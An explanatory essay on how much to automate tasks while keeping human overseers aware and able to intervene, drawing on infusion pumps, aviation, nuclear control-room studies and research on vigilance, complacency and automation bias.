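# How much to automate: delegating tasks while keeping people aware and able to intervene

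## What is gained and lost when a task is handed to a machine?

The textbook chapter *Automation* gives the standard definition of automation as the use of a device or system to do all or part of what a person used to do or conceivably could do. Delegation means handing over a task, or one stage of it, in this way. Researchers in human factors, the study of people working with machines, have asked since about 1950 how much to delegate, first in air traffic control and later in chemical plants, cockpits, cars, hospitals and software. Most automated systems still need an overseer, a person who watches the system and steps in when necessary. Delegation usually improves routine performance, which is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works. It may also harm failure performance, which is how well the person does when the automation stops or makes mistakes.

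Hospital infusion, the delivery of drugs and fluids into a patient's vein, has become much more automated in about fifty years. Before the 1970s, the drug ran in by gravity and staff regulated the drip by hand, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*. Hospitals then adopted pumps that held the rate a nurse entered in millilitres per hour. "Smart" pumps, in clinical use since 1996, added a library of drugs with safe dose limits and an alert for settings outside them. The newest pumps link to the patient's electronic record. A nurse scans a barcode, the record system sends the pump an order that a prescriber has written and a pharmacist has approved, and the settings appear on the pump's screen for the nurse to check and accept.

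*Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes the change at Parkview Health, a group of eleven hospitals in the American Midwest. It estimates that linked pumps save about 86% of manual keystrokes. The average yearly rate of manual overrides fell from 2.6% before the programme to 0.36% by October 2022, and edits to pump programs fell from 1.27 to 0.18 per hundred. Parkview also trained its nurses and watched the pump data closely during those years, so the link explains only part of these declines.

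On the other side of the ledger, the nurse no longer picks the care area, the drug, the concentration and the rate. An American hospital manager in *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* summed up what remains as "yes, I accept, I accept". Someone who enters four settings has to look at each of them at least once. Someone who accepts four settings may not. The nurse also gets less practice at programming by hand, and Parkview still needs hand programming in cardiac arrests, trauma, emergency transport and computer downtime, which are bad moments to be rusty. (This loss is an inference. The Parkview figures cover overrides, edits and errors, and contain no measure of what nurses noticed or remembered.)

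The link also failed there after software upgrades, when the rate field on the pumps stopped filling in automatically. Pump logs showed 80 to 90 failures over two months and then more than 900 in two weeks. Nurses noticed because the field was empty, but a wrong number would have been harder to notice.

### Awareness and the ability to intervene

To catch a wrong number, the nurse needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Mica Endsley, who first formally defined the term in 1988, treats these as three levels, each of which depends on the one before. Suppose a patient is on heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting. The nurse sees the pump's rate, the latest clotting test and a bruise around the needle (perception), realises that together they mean too much heparin (comprehension), and foresees that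 the patient will bleed if the pump keeps running (projection). Displaying the correct numbers does not ensure that the nurse notices them, and a nurse who does notice them may still not understand what they mean or foresee the bleeding.

To intervene, a person who is aware of a problem also needs skill, time, authority and technical means, such as a stop button or a working manual mode. None of these makes up for the lack of another. A nurse who sees an overdose coming, knows the pump well and has ten minutes to act still cannot prevent it if the hospital allows only a doctor to make the change and the doctor is not answering the phone. On the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, pilots had the means to intervene but lacked the awareness and skill. Its MCAS software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. A manual override existed, but *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman,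 2020) recounts that the user manual did not mention the software and nobody had trained the pilots to switch to manual. Two of the aircraft crashed. Meaningful human control, a term from debates about moral responsibility, is the broader requirement that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands their role.

How much of this ability a person can use depends on the role the design gives them. Practitioners distinguish three roles. A human in the loop decides each case, as when the pump does nothing until the nurse presses "accept". A human on the loop watches and can veto, so the machine acts unless somebody stops it. A human out of the loop has no part in the decision, as with an airbag, which has to inflate before anyone could react. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris divided the range into five levels, which the American research organisation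 MITRE summarises as no automation, suggestions from the system, action by the system with the person's agreement, action subject to veto, and full automation.

Letting a machine act unless a person vetoes it, instead of requiring the person's agreement first, reverses the effect of inattention. If a nurse has to run to another bed before responding, a pump that needs agreement stays idle, while one that allows only a veto starts.

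### Describing the amount of automation

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues wrote a report on air navigation and traffic control that included eleven statements now known as the Fitts list. They wrote that people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

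The Fitts list came with a warning that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. The warning has held up better than the list, since pattern perception and inductive reasoning can no longer safely be listed as human strengths. In 1962 Fitts said he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) nonetheless defends it as a simple theory of what engineers in fact automate. It is harder to use as a guide to what they should automate because, as Fitts also saw, once someone can describe exactly how a person performs a function, an engineer can in principle build a machine to perform it. The human column therefore lists the functions that nobody can yet describe exactly.

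Many designers allocate tasks without making the Fitts comparison of what people and machines each do well. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), drawing on the engineer William Rouse, describes two such methods. In "leftover" allocation, designers automate everything they can and people get what remains. In economic allocation, a person keeps a function only where a machine would cost more. Neither method takes account of what people are like. The Fitts comparison does, but Inagaki points out that it fixes the division permanently, whereas people tire and circumstances change. Airline pilots commonly change the division during a flight. They steer the aircraft themselves at takeoff, leave the vertical path to the automation in the climb, hand over the rest in the cruise and take some control back for landing. A transfer of control from machine to person during operation is called a takeover.

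The best-known scale of automation came from work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, the subject of Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In a later simplified version its ten levels run roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything unaided.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests a single option.
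5. The computer carries out its suggestion once the person approves.
6. The computer acts after a set time unless the person vetoes.
7. The computer acts, then always reports.
8. The computer acts and reports only on request.
9. The computer acts and reports only when its own program calls for a report.
10. The computer decides and acts with no reference to the person.

The linked pump is at level five. So is an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, with little instruction between steps) whenever it shows an approval prompt, a request for permission before a particular action. However, the scale mixes two matters, since levels one to six mostly concern who chooses, while levels seven to nine concern what the person learns afterwards. It also barely covers the work that comes before a choice.

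*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Inagaki's example is the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which tells the pilots to climb or descend but has no connection to the controls. It automates much of the choice but none of the action. Automation at the earliest stage can matter just as much. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the aircraft's systems may delay the fire bell until the plane reaches, say, 400 feet, to avoid distracting the crew, which means the designers have decided in advance what the pilots will know and when.

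Three settings of the infusion task look like this on the four stages:

| Stage | Pump set in millilitres per hour | Smart pump with dose limits | Pump linked to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Nurse reads the order | Nurse reads the order and finds the drug in the library | Barcode scan brings the order to the pump |
| Analysing it | Nurse works out the rate and judges its safety | Software checks the entry against dose limits | Software checks the limits; nurse reviews the screen |
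| Choosing an action | Nurse sets the rate | Nurse sets the dose and responds to alerts | Ordered settings fill the screen; nurse accepts |
| Carrying it out | Pump delivers | Pump delivers | Pump delivers and sends data back to the record |

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, ranked by which stages it covers and how independently it acts in each. It rises from left to right because the machine does more at some stages and less at none. Designs cannot always be ranked this way. If one design does all the analysis and leaves the nurse to choose the dose, while another does little analysis but picks the dose, neither can be called more automated, because there is no common scale for comparing work at different stages.

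The machine also decides less in the right-hand column than it seems to. The prescriber chose the dose, and the link sent it to the pump without the nurse having to enter it, so part of what the nurse gave up went to a colleague. A pump that chose its own doses using body sensors, one of the designs Shneiderman considers, would be a bigger step because the machine would then take over the third stage.

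### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong when tasks are automated. It deals mainly with process plants, where operators in a control room run chemical or power equipment. Bainbridge argues that designers see the operator as unreliable and want to eliminate the role, but they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes handling abnormal conditions and may come with little support. The operator must now watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, call for help or take over.

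Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, whereas a beginner's output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when they take over. They may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy corrections. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they will probably have neither.

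Knowledge also fades without use. People readily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching does not replace this experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. Parkview may now be relying on similar experience. Its staff had worked with the older version of their main pump since 2009 and already knew how to operate it manually well when the link arrived.

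Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs time to understand the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must act immediately after a failure doesn't have this time and has to act on very little information.

The operator's remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happened. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The deeper problem is that if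 management installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster and more accurately than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and management brought in the computer because it doubted human judgement.

Later researchers named two ways people fail at overseeing machines. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it.

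She concludes that the automated systems that work best may need the most spending on operator training. These systems seldom need a person to intervene, so operators no longer get training from the work itself. This conclusion runs against the usual business case for automation.

Bainbridge drew this argument from several kinds of studies and did not claim that it holds everywhere. Where a process can stop cheaply and safely, an automatic shutdown removes the need for a person to take over. She also cited contrary evidence. In one study, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with the autopilot on reported planning less deeply when the trouble lay in the flying conditions, and more deeply when it lay in the aircraft, presumably because they had attention to spare. Her argument did lead to a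 claim that experimenters could test, which is that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. This is called the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther.

Little of this was new in 1983. De Winter and Dodou found that the Fitts report had already called for "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over from them. The report also predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose manual flying skill, and it recommended active roles for air traffic controllers so they would keep track of the traffic. Over the next three decades, designers used the report's list but ignored these warnings.

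### Objections to a single scale

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), argue that automation transforms the work and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They reject the assumption behind levels and stages of automation that a task is a fixed quantity of work that moves between a person and a machine. In their view, a table of who does what misses the effects that matter, and designers should ask instead how to make people and automation "get along together".

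The infusion case supports them surprisingly well. Linking the pumps saved nurses keystrokes but also created new work. Parkview now has a nurse whose job includes reading the pump data every month, it updates the drug library every two months instead of quarterly, and it gave its nurses a two-hour class with simulated infusions. Elsewhere, nurses caring for newborns ran 11–16% of infusions outside the dose-limit software, and *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* traces this to a library that lacked many of the fluids in use. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, cite a similar case from heart surgery, where anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams became so used to doing this that they called the result the "normal" screen.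 Hollnagel and Dekker argue that this ability to improvise keeps automated systems running, although designers tend to treat it as a source of error.

Someone still has to decide whether to build the link, and De Winter and Dodou complain that this whole school of thought gives no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function and that its claims are hard to test. That seems fair, though less so of *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), which names two properties that a designer can at least check for. People must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. Parasuraman and colleagues, who built the stage model, also recognized that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and gave this as a reason for choosing its level with care.

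Researchers still dispute how much the scale predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex plants, agree with the engineer David Kaber that models of levels and stages may not describe how people behave in real operating environments. The nuclear industry has not settled the matter either. *Function Allocation* (2025), a review for plant designers, returned to the Fitts list and the levels to look for methods that do more than describe roles. It is probably safest to use the scale to describe a design, and to find out separately how the design affects the people working with it.

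Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the scale for a different reason. It treats every increase in automation as a loss of human control. He puts the two on separate axes and says that designers should often aim high on both. His example is again a pump, this time for pain relief. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount and is low on both axes. A pump that selects doses from sensor data is high on automation only. A pump that the patient triggers is high on control only, and needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. The design he prefers keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to set a suitable dose, explains its limits to the patient, and reports to a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

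Too much human control is also a danger, which the two axes can show but the single line hides. Shneiderman gives the example of interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust before the aircraft is on the ground, which few people would want removed. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls the two risks over-automation and over-control.

Shneiderman's case is strongest where control means getting the result one wants. A phone camera sets its own focus and exposure, yet its user has more say over the picture than before. His case is weaker where control means being able to intervene when the automation is wrong. In the pain pump design he prefers, the patient decides when to ask for relief but cannot check the dose the software selects. The control centre staff must watch hundreds of pumps that nearly always work, a job Bainbridge thought impossible. Shneiderman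 grants part of this criticism, listing the loss of skills people need when automation fails and the difficulty of staying vigilant with little to do as open questions for his framework. He also calls for objective measures of control that would let anyone place a real design on his axes.

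## Does more automation leave people less able to cope when it fails?

Researchers test the routine-failure trade-off by giving people the same task with different degrees of automation, letting them get used to it, and then making the automation fail. If the trade-off is real, the people with the most automation will do best before the failure and worst after it. Such experiments have been run since about 1990, mostly on students at simulated control panels, and the results vary a good deal. Researchers also disagree about whether the trade-off holds for trained professionals doing realistic work.

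### One experiment in detail

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system ran by itself until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. The student then had to identify which of nine possible faults had occurred, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Everyone began with a 40-minute block of unaided work. For the next three blocks, one group continued unaided and three groups each got a different computer aid. The simplest aid diagnosed the fault. A more automated aid also listed the actions to take, and the most automated aid carried them out once the student had confirmed its plan.

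Routine performance improved, as the trade-off predicts. In the first block the groups diagnosed 81–87% of faults correctly at the first attempt, and with any of the aids they got almost all right. Students with the most automated aid took 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with about 28 with the other aids, and the oxygen level was off target for 103 seconds instead of about 140.

In the last block the experimenters took the aids away. Students who had used either of the simpler aids now controlled the oxygen considerably better than in their first block, presumably because they had practised. Students who had used the most automated aid, which had controlled it for them, got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and the effect appeared only in oxygen control. No group became reliably worse at diagnosing faults.

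The experiment also tested another kind of failure. At the end of the fourth block, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, and between 36% and 50% of the students in each aided group followed it. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. Having an aid therefore did the harm, but its degree of automation made no detectable difference, since the group with the most automated aid had the lowest error rate but the differences between aided groups were small enough to be chance. Checking gave little protection, as 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

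### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined this experiment with 17 others in a meta-analysis. The original papers rarely reported how large their effects were, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the designs by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They then ranked them by how well people did, treating two designs as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. To measure performance after a failure, they counted only how well people did the task by hand once the automation had broken down completely.

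To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of designs in an experiment. When no two designs have the same degree of automation, it is

τ = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

where N is the number of pairs, C the number in which the more automated design gave the higher result, D the number in which it gave the lower one, and T the number of ties. A value of +1 means that the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 that it fell with every step. In the life-support experiment the three aids form three pairs. After the breakdown, the most automated aid ranked below each of the others, and the other two tied, so τ = −2/√(3 × 2) = −.816.

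The averages across experiments were:

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

If there were no ties, .509 would mean that the more automated design did better in about three out of four pairs, and −.337 would mean that it did worse in about two out of three. All four signs fit the trade-off, including the negative one for workload, which means that people felt less burdened.

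The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the cost. The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if automation made no difference. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. This is defensible because they had a prediction, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and only routine performance would then pass the usual threshold of .05. The p-value of .056 reported for workload also seems to be a mistake, because the published test statistic, −1.284 from twelve experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11.

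Tau also doesn't measure how much worse people became. The −.816 from the life-support experiment is one of the strongest failure values in the set, yet Manzey and colleagues themselves called the underlying effect weak.

### Disagreement between the experiments

The averages combine results that point in opposite directions. In the 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, who compared their five levels of automation, failure performance and situation awareness both fell as automation increased (−.837 for each), about as clear a cost as the method can show. In a 1999 experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, routine performance rose with automation (.637), failure performance hardly changed (.025), and situation awareness improved (.597), although people also reported a heavier workload (.804). Both experiments gave people a single task, so competing tasks cannot explain the difference. The meta-analysis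 found no other explanation among the factors it tested, including participants' expertise and the type of display, but with so few experiments it could easily have missed one.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that intermediate levels of automation are best because they relieve people of some work while keeping them involved enough to take over. The meta-analysis rejects this as a general rule because each increase in automation seems to add some risk. Tau cannot really settle this, though, because it only detects a steady rise or fall. If people cope best at intermediate levels and worse at both ends, the pairs largely cancel out and tau is close to zero, as it would be if automation had no effect. Some tasks may have an intermediate optimum, but researchers would have to look for it task by task.

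The meta-analysis proposes stopping at a more specific point, between automation that analyses the situation and automation that chooses the action. In the six experiments that compared designs on either side of this boundary, the average rose to .68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for failure performance. The researchers' explanation is that people who still choose the actions stay aware of the situation. They recommend leaving people some part in both choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

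Very little evidence supports the −.90 figure. Only two of the six experiments measured manual work after a breakdown, and Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin ran both. In the life-support experiment, students whose aid chose the actions still improved at manual control. Manual control suffered only when the aid also carried out the actions, which is one stage later than the proposed boundary.

Experiments with wrong advice, which the meta-analysis did not count as failure performance, are better evidence for the boundary. In one, described by Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two aids with commercial pilots flying into ice. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel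 from the aircraft's motion that something did not fit. Performance dropped more with the aid that made recommendations. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in military command decisions, with the largest drops when the aid recommended a single best option.

The meta-analysis's own data do not support its conclusion that a division of work can serve either routine performance and low workload or awareness and manual skill, but not both. In three of the nine experiments with failure data, routine performance clearly rose with automation while failure performance held steady or improved. Some of those experiments may have been too small to detect a decline in failure performance. But Lorenz and colleagues (2002), using an earlier version of the life-support task, found that people coped better after a breakdown if their aid had acted on its own unless they vetoed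 it. Manzey and colleagues report that these people had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. They also warn that the result is hard to interpret because the veto had a time limit and practice had a strong effect.

### A test with nuclear operators

Most of this evidence comes from students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how well people worked manually after the automation failed, and it scored zero. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may predict how people perform on simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they see little sign of it in complex work.

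The zero may not mean there was no effect. The experiment had 20 controllers, who did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand (p = .14). The meta-analysis scores every non-significant difference as zero, so a small experiment will often get a zero even when there is an effect. Experiments on professionals are usually small (one of the other three had six participants) because few professionals can spare a day for a simulator.

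Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a more demanding study. It used data from 2002, when eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room in Halden, Norway. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using computerised procedures with four degrees of automation, the lowest of them manual. During the test, one relief valve stuck open and the software could not go on to its next step. Later, a plant disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the faulty system back into use. Each time, the operators had to close a second valve quickly to stop the plant losing coolant.

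Crews with more automation were not reliably slower or worse at handling the fault, and they did not report a lower workload. Their scores on a test of situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be wary of predictions based on simple tasks.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, disagreed. They raised five objections of widely varying strength in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; "DOA" stands for degree of automation).

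**The original fault was in the plant, not the software.** Wickens and colleagues say that a proper test would make the support software itself break down or give wrong instructions. More automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve if the automation is working. The distinction is less clear in practice. The stuck valve also stopped the software, so the crew did lose its help, and the software on the Boeing 737 MAX did what its designers had programmed it to do, using data from a faulty sensor. The Halden result therefore applies to automation that visibly stops. It is little evidence of whether a crew would notice software that had skipped a step, which is harder to spot and probably more dangerous.

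**Nobody measured routine performance.** Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge this, and it means the experiment cannot show a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. However, few people doubt that automation helps while it works. They disagree about whether it makes people perform worse after it fails, and an experiment can test that on its own. The meta-analysis also drew its two averages from different sets of experiments.

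*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an earlier nuclear experiment in a French simulator, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. The evidence is weak because the published statistics imply only about six participants, who worked alone instead of in crews and were free to ignore the software. Most of them also seem to have been engineers, although a table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.

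The strongest objection is that the awareness test was unsuitable. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues argue that the test partly measured general knowledge of the plant and missed awareness of changing values, which operators need in order to respond. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning chose the test because the usual method, freezing the simulation and asking questions, interrupts the work. They can also fairly reply that the meta-analysis was lenient about what counted as a measure of awareness, since it treated errors such as following wrong advice as signs of lost awareness. Even so, the rise in scores is poor evidence that automation made the operators more aware.

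One objection is that eight crews are too few, so a real decline could go unnoticed. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to all five objections and stood by their conclusion. To address this one, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which raised the statistical power to .94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The differences in response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and .70). That largely answers the objection, although a smaller effect could still exist and might matter in a nuclear plant.

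**With more automation, the operators reported more trouble staying in the loop and cooperating with the system.** Both trends were statistically clear, and Wickens and colleagues think the paper gave them too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar software, and that experiments exist because opinions can be wrong. This is reasonable, but their own result on awareness also relies on a questionnaire, and they discount one that points the other way. The two results may both be right. Experienced crews may have felt out of the loop and worked harder to make up for it, in which case their performance would hold up until they had too much else to do.

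Another weakness is that the crews had reason to expect a fault after the first run, because a relief valve stuck open in all four versions of the scenario that each crew went through. The task still stayed difficult, and some crews never found the solution. But people often miss the first failure of a reliable system and then do better at catching later ones, so an experiment with repeated failures may underestimate the harm from a rare one. Many of the student experiments have the same weakness.

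### What would count against the trade-off

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, so they count a good experiment without the effect as strong evidence against it. Its defenders say that more automation makes trouble more likely, but that other factors such as competing tasks and display design also matter, so some experiments will show no effect. The defenders' interpretation is more plausible given how much the results vary, but it is less useful to a designer, who wants to know what will happen with one particular system.

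The meta-analysis also raises the possibility that performance during failures stays flat as automation increases and falls only beyond some point. A designer could then automate up to that point without making people worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether this explains the French result. Perhaps it does, but unless someone can say in advance where the fall begins, almost any experiment that finds no decline would fit the theory.

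Their other studies suggest that such a point would be hard to find in a working plant. In one, three experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the plant's controllers and safety systems had done, but found that they could justify almost any ranking by changing the formula. In another study, from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with the faults. Screening identified 17 episodes in which an operator had probably lost track of what was happening, but after experts examined them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not dropped as expected. The study looked only at high automation, so it cannot show whether less automation would have been better.

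Accident reports are the other main source of evidence on professionals, and Wickens and colleagues cite them in support of the trade-off. In 2019, the researcher Valerie Gawron listed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In more than half of them, the crew had lost track of the situation. This proves that it can happen to experienced crews on real flights, but not that more automation makes it more common, because the list omits flights on which the crew noticed a failure and dealt with it, and accidents that automation prevented.

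The argument resumed in 2024, still largely over the 2002 data. Meanwhile, Jamieson and Skraaning say that experimenters rely too much on automation that stops for no apparent reason, whereas real accidents often begin with a bad sensor reading or two automatic systems working against each other. New simulator studies at Halden are testing how nuclear operators respond to such failures.

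## Why do attention, understanding and skill fade?

An overseer who misses a machine's error may have been looking elsewhere, may have trusted the machine over the evidence, or may not have understood what it was doing. An overseer who does notice the error may be too out of practice to correct it. Experiments can partly separate these causes, which matters because they need different remedies. More practice at manual flying, for example, will not help a pilot who never noticed that the autopilot had changed its behaviour.

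### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective watching may be too long. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* cites later work in which vigilance fell within 10 minutes on a simple monitoring task.

People also miss things because those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When untrained people search for a target that appears in 10% of images or fewer, they can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well below 1% of cases in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. It also notes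 that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A momentary lapse therefore explains a miss less easily than it would if the signal were a brief flash.

In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. They added mammograms with known cancers to the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancers stayed rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Because the images were identical, difficulty cannot explain the gap, though radiologists may also behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for airport security officers and for drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. The 95% miss rate for baggage screeners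 that also appears in this literature is weaker evidence, because it comes from undercover agents who tried to smuggle banned items through checkpoints, and nobody measured how the same screeners did when such items were common.

People may miss rare targets because their attention drifts when little happens, or because they come to expect nothing, and so demand more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. When researchers mix a common target and a rare one in the same session, attention should be equally good for both. People still miss the rare one more often, so drifting attention cannot be the whole cause. In other experiments, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. They also increased false alarms, as would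 be expected if people had started to demand less evidence.

Someone overseeing a reliable machine is watching for a rare target, the machine's errors. Someone answering an AI agent's approval prompts is in the same position when nearly all the requests are harmless.

### Complacency

Overseers usually have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave students a simulated flight with three tasks. The students steered and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in whenever the automation missed a fault. For some students, the automation caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

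Students noticed about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, students had only the gauges to watch and noticed nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied. Boredom alone therefore does not explain the result. The students with constant reliability missed failures when other tasks needed their attention and they had no reason to keep checking the automation.

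*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) builds a general account on such findings. It describes complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not prevent it. The account also covers people who look at the right display without taking it in, as most of the misled students in the life-support experiment seem to have done.

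Moving attention away from a machine that works is often sensible, which makes complacency hard to prove. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected around 2000 that a missed failure is no evidence of complacency. Someone who divides their attention optimally between several tasks will check a reliable system only occasionally, and so will miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal overseer would have checked and show that people checked less. The 1993 experiment had no such standard, so it shows that constant automation draws attention away, but not that the students checked less often than they should have.

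### Automation bias

Automation bias includes both omission errors (missing what the machine did not report) and commission errors (following its wrong advice). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, produced both in a simulated flight task with 80 students, half with gauges and a computer aid and half with only the gauges. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

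Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

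These drops overstate the harm, because the correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures. Comparing against unaided work would be fairer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites such a comparison with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely (presumably an odds ratio) and wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. On the other hand, the radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases. With a more accurate product, they would have seen fewer errors and might have been even less prepared for them.

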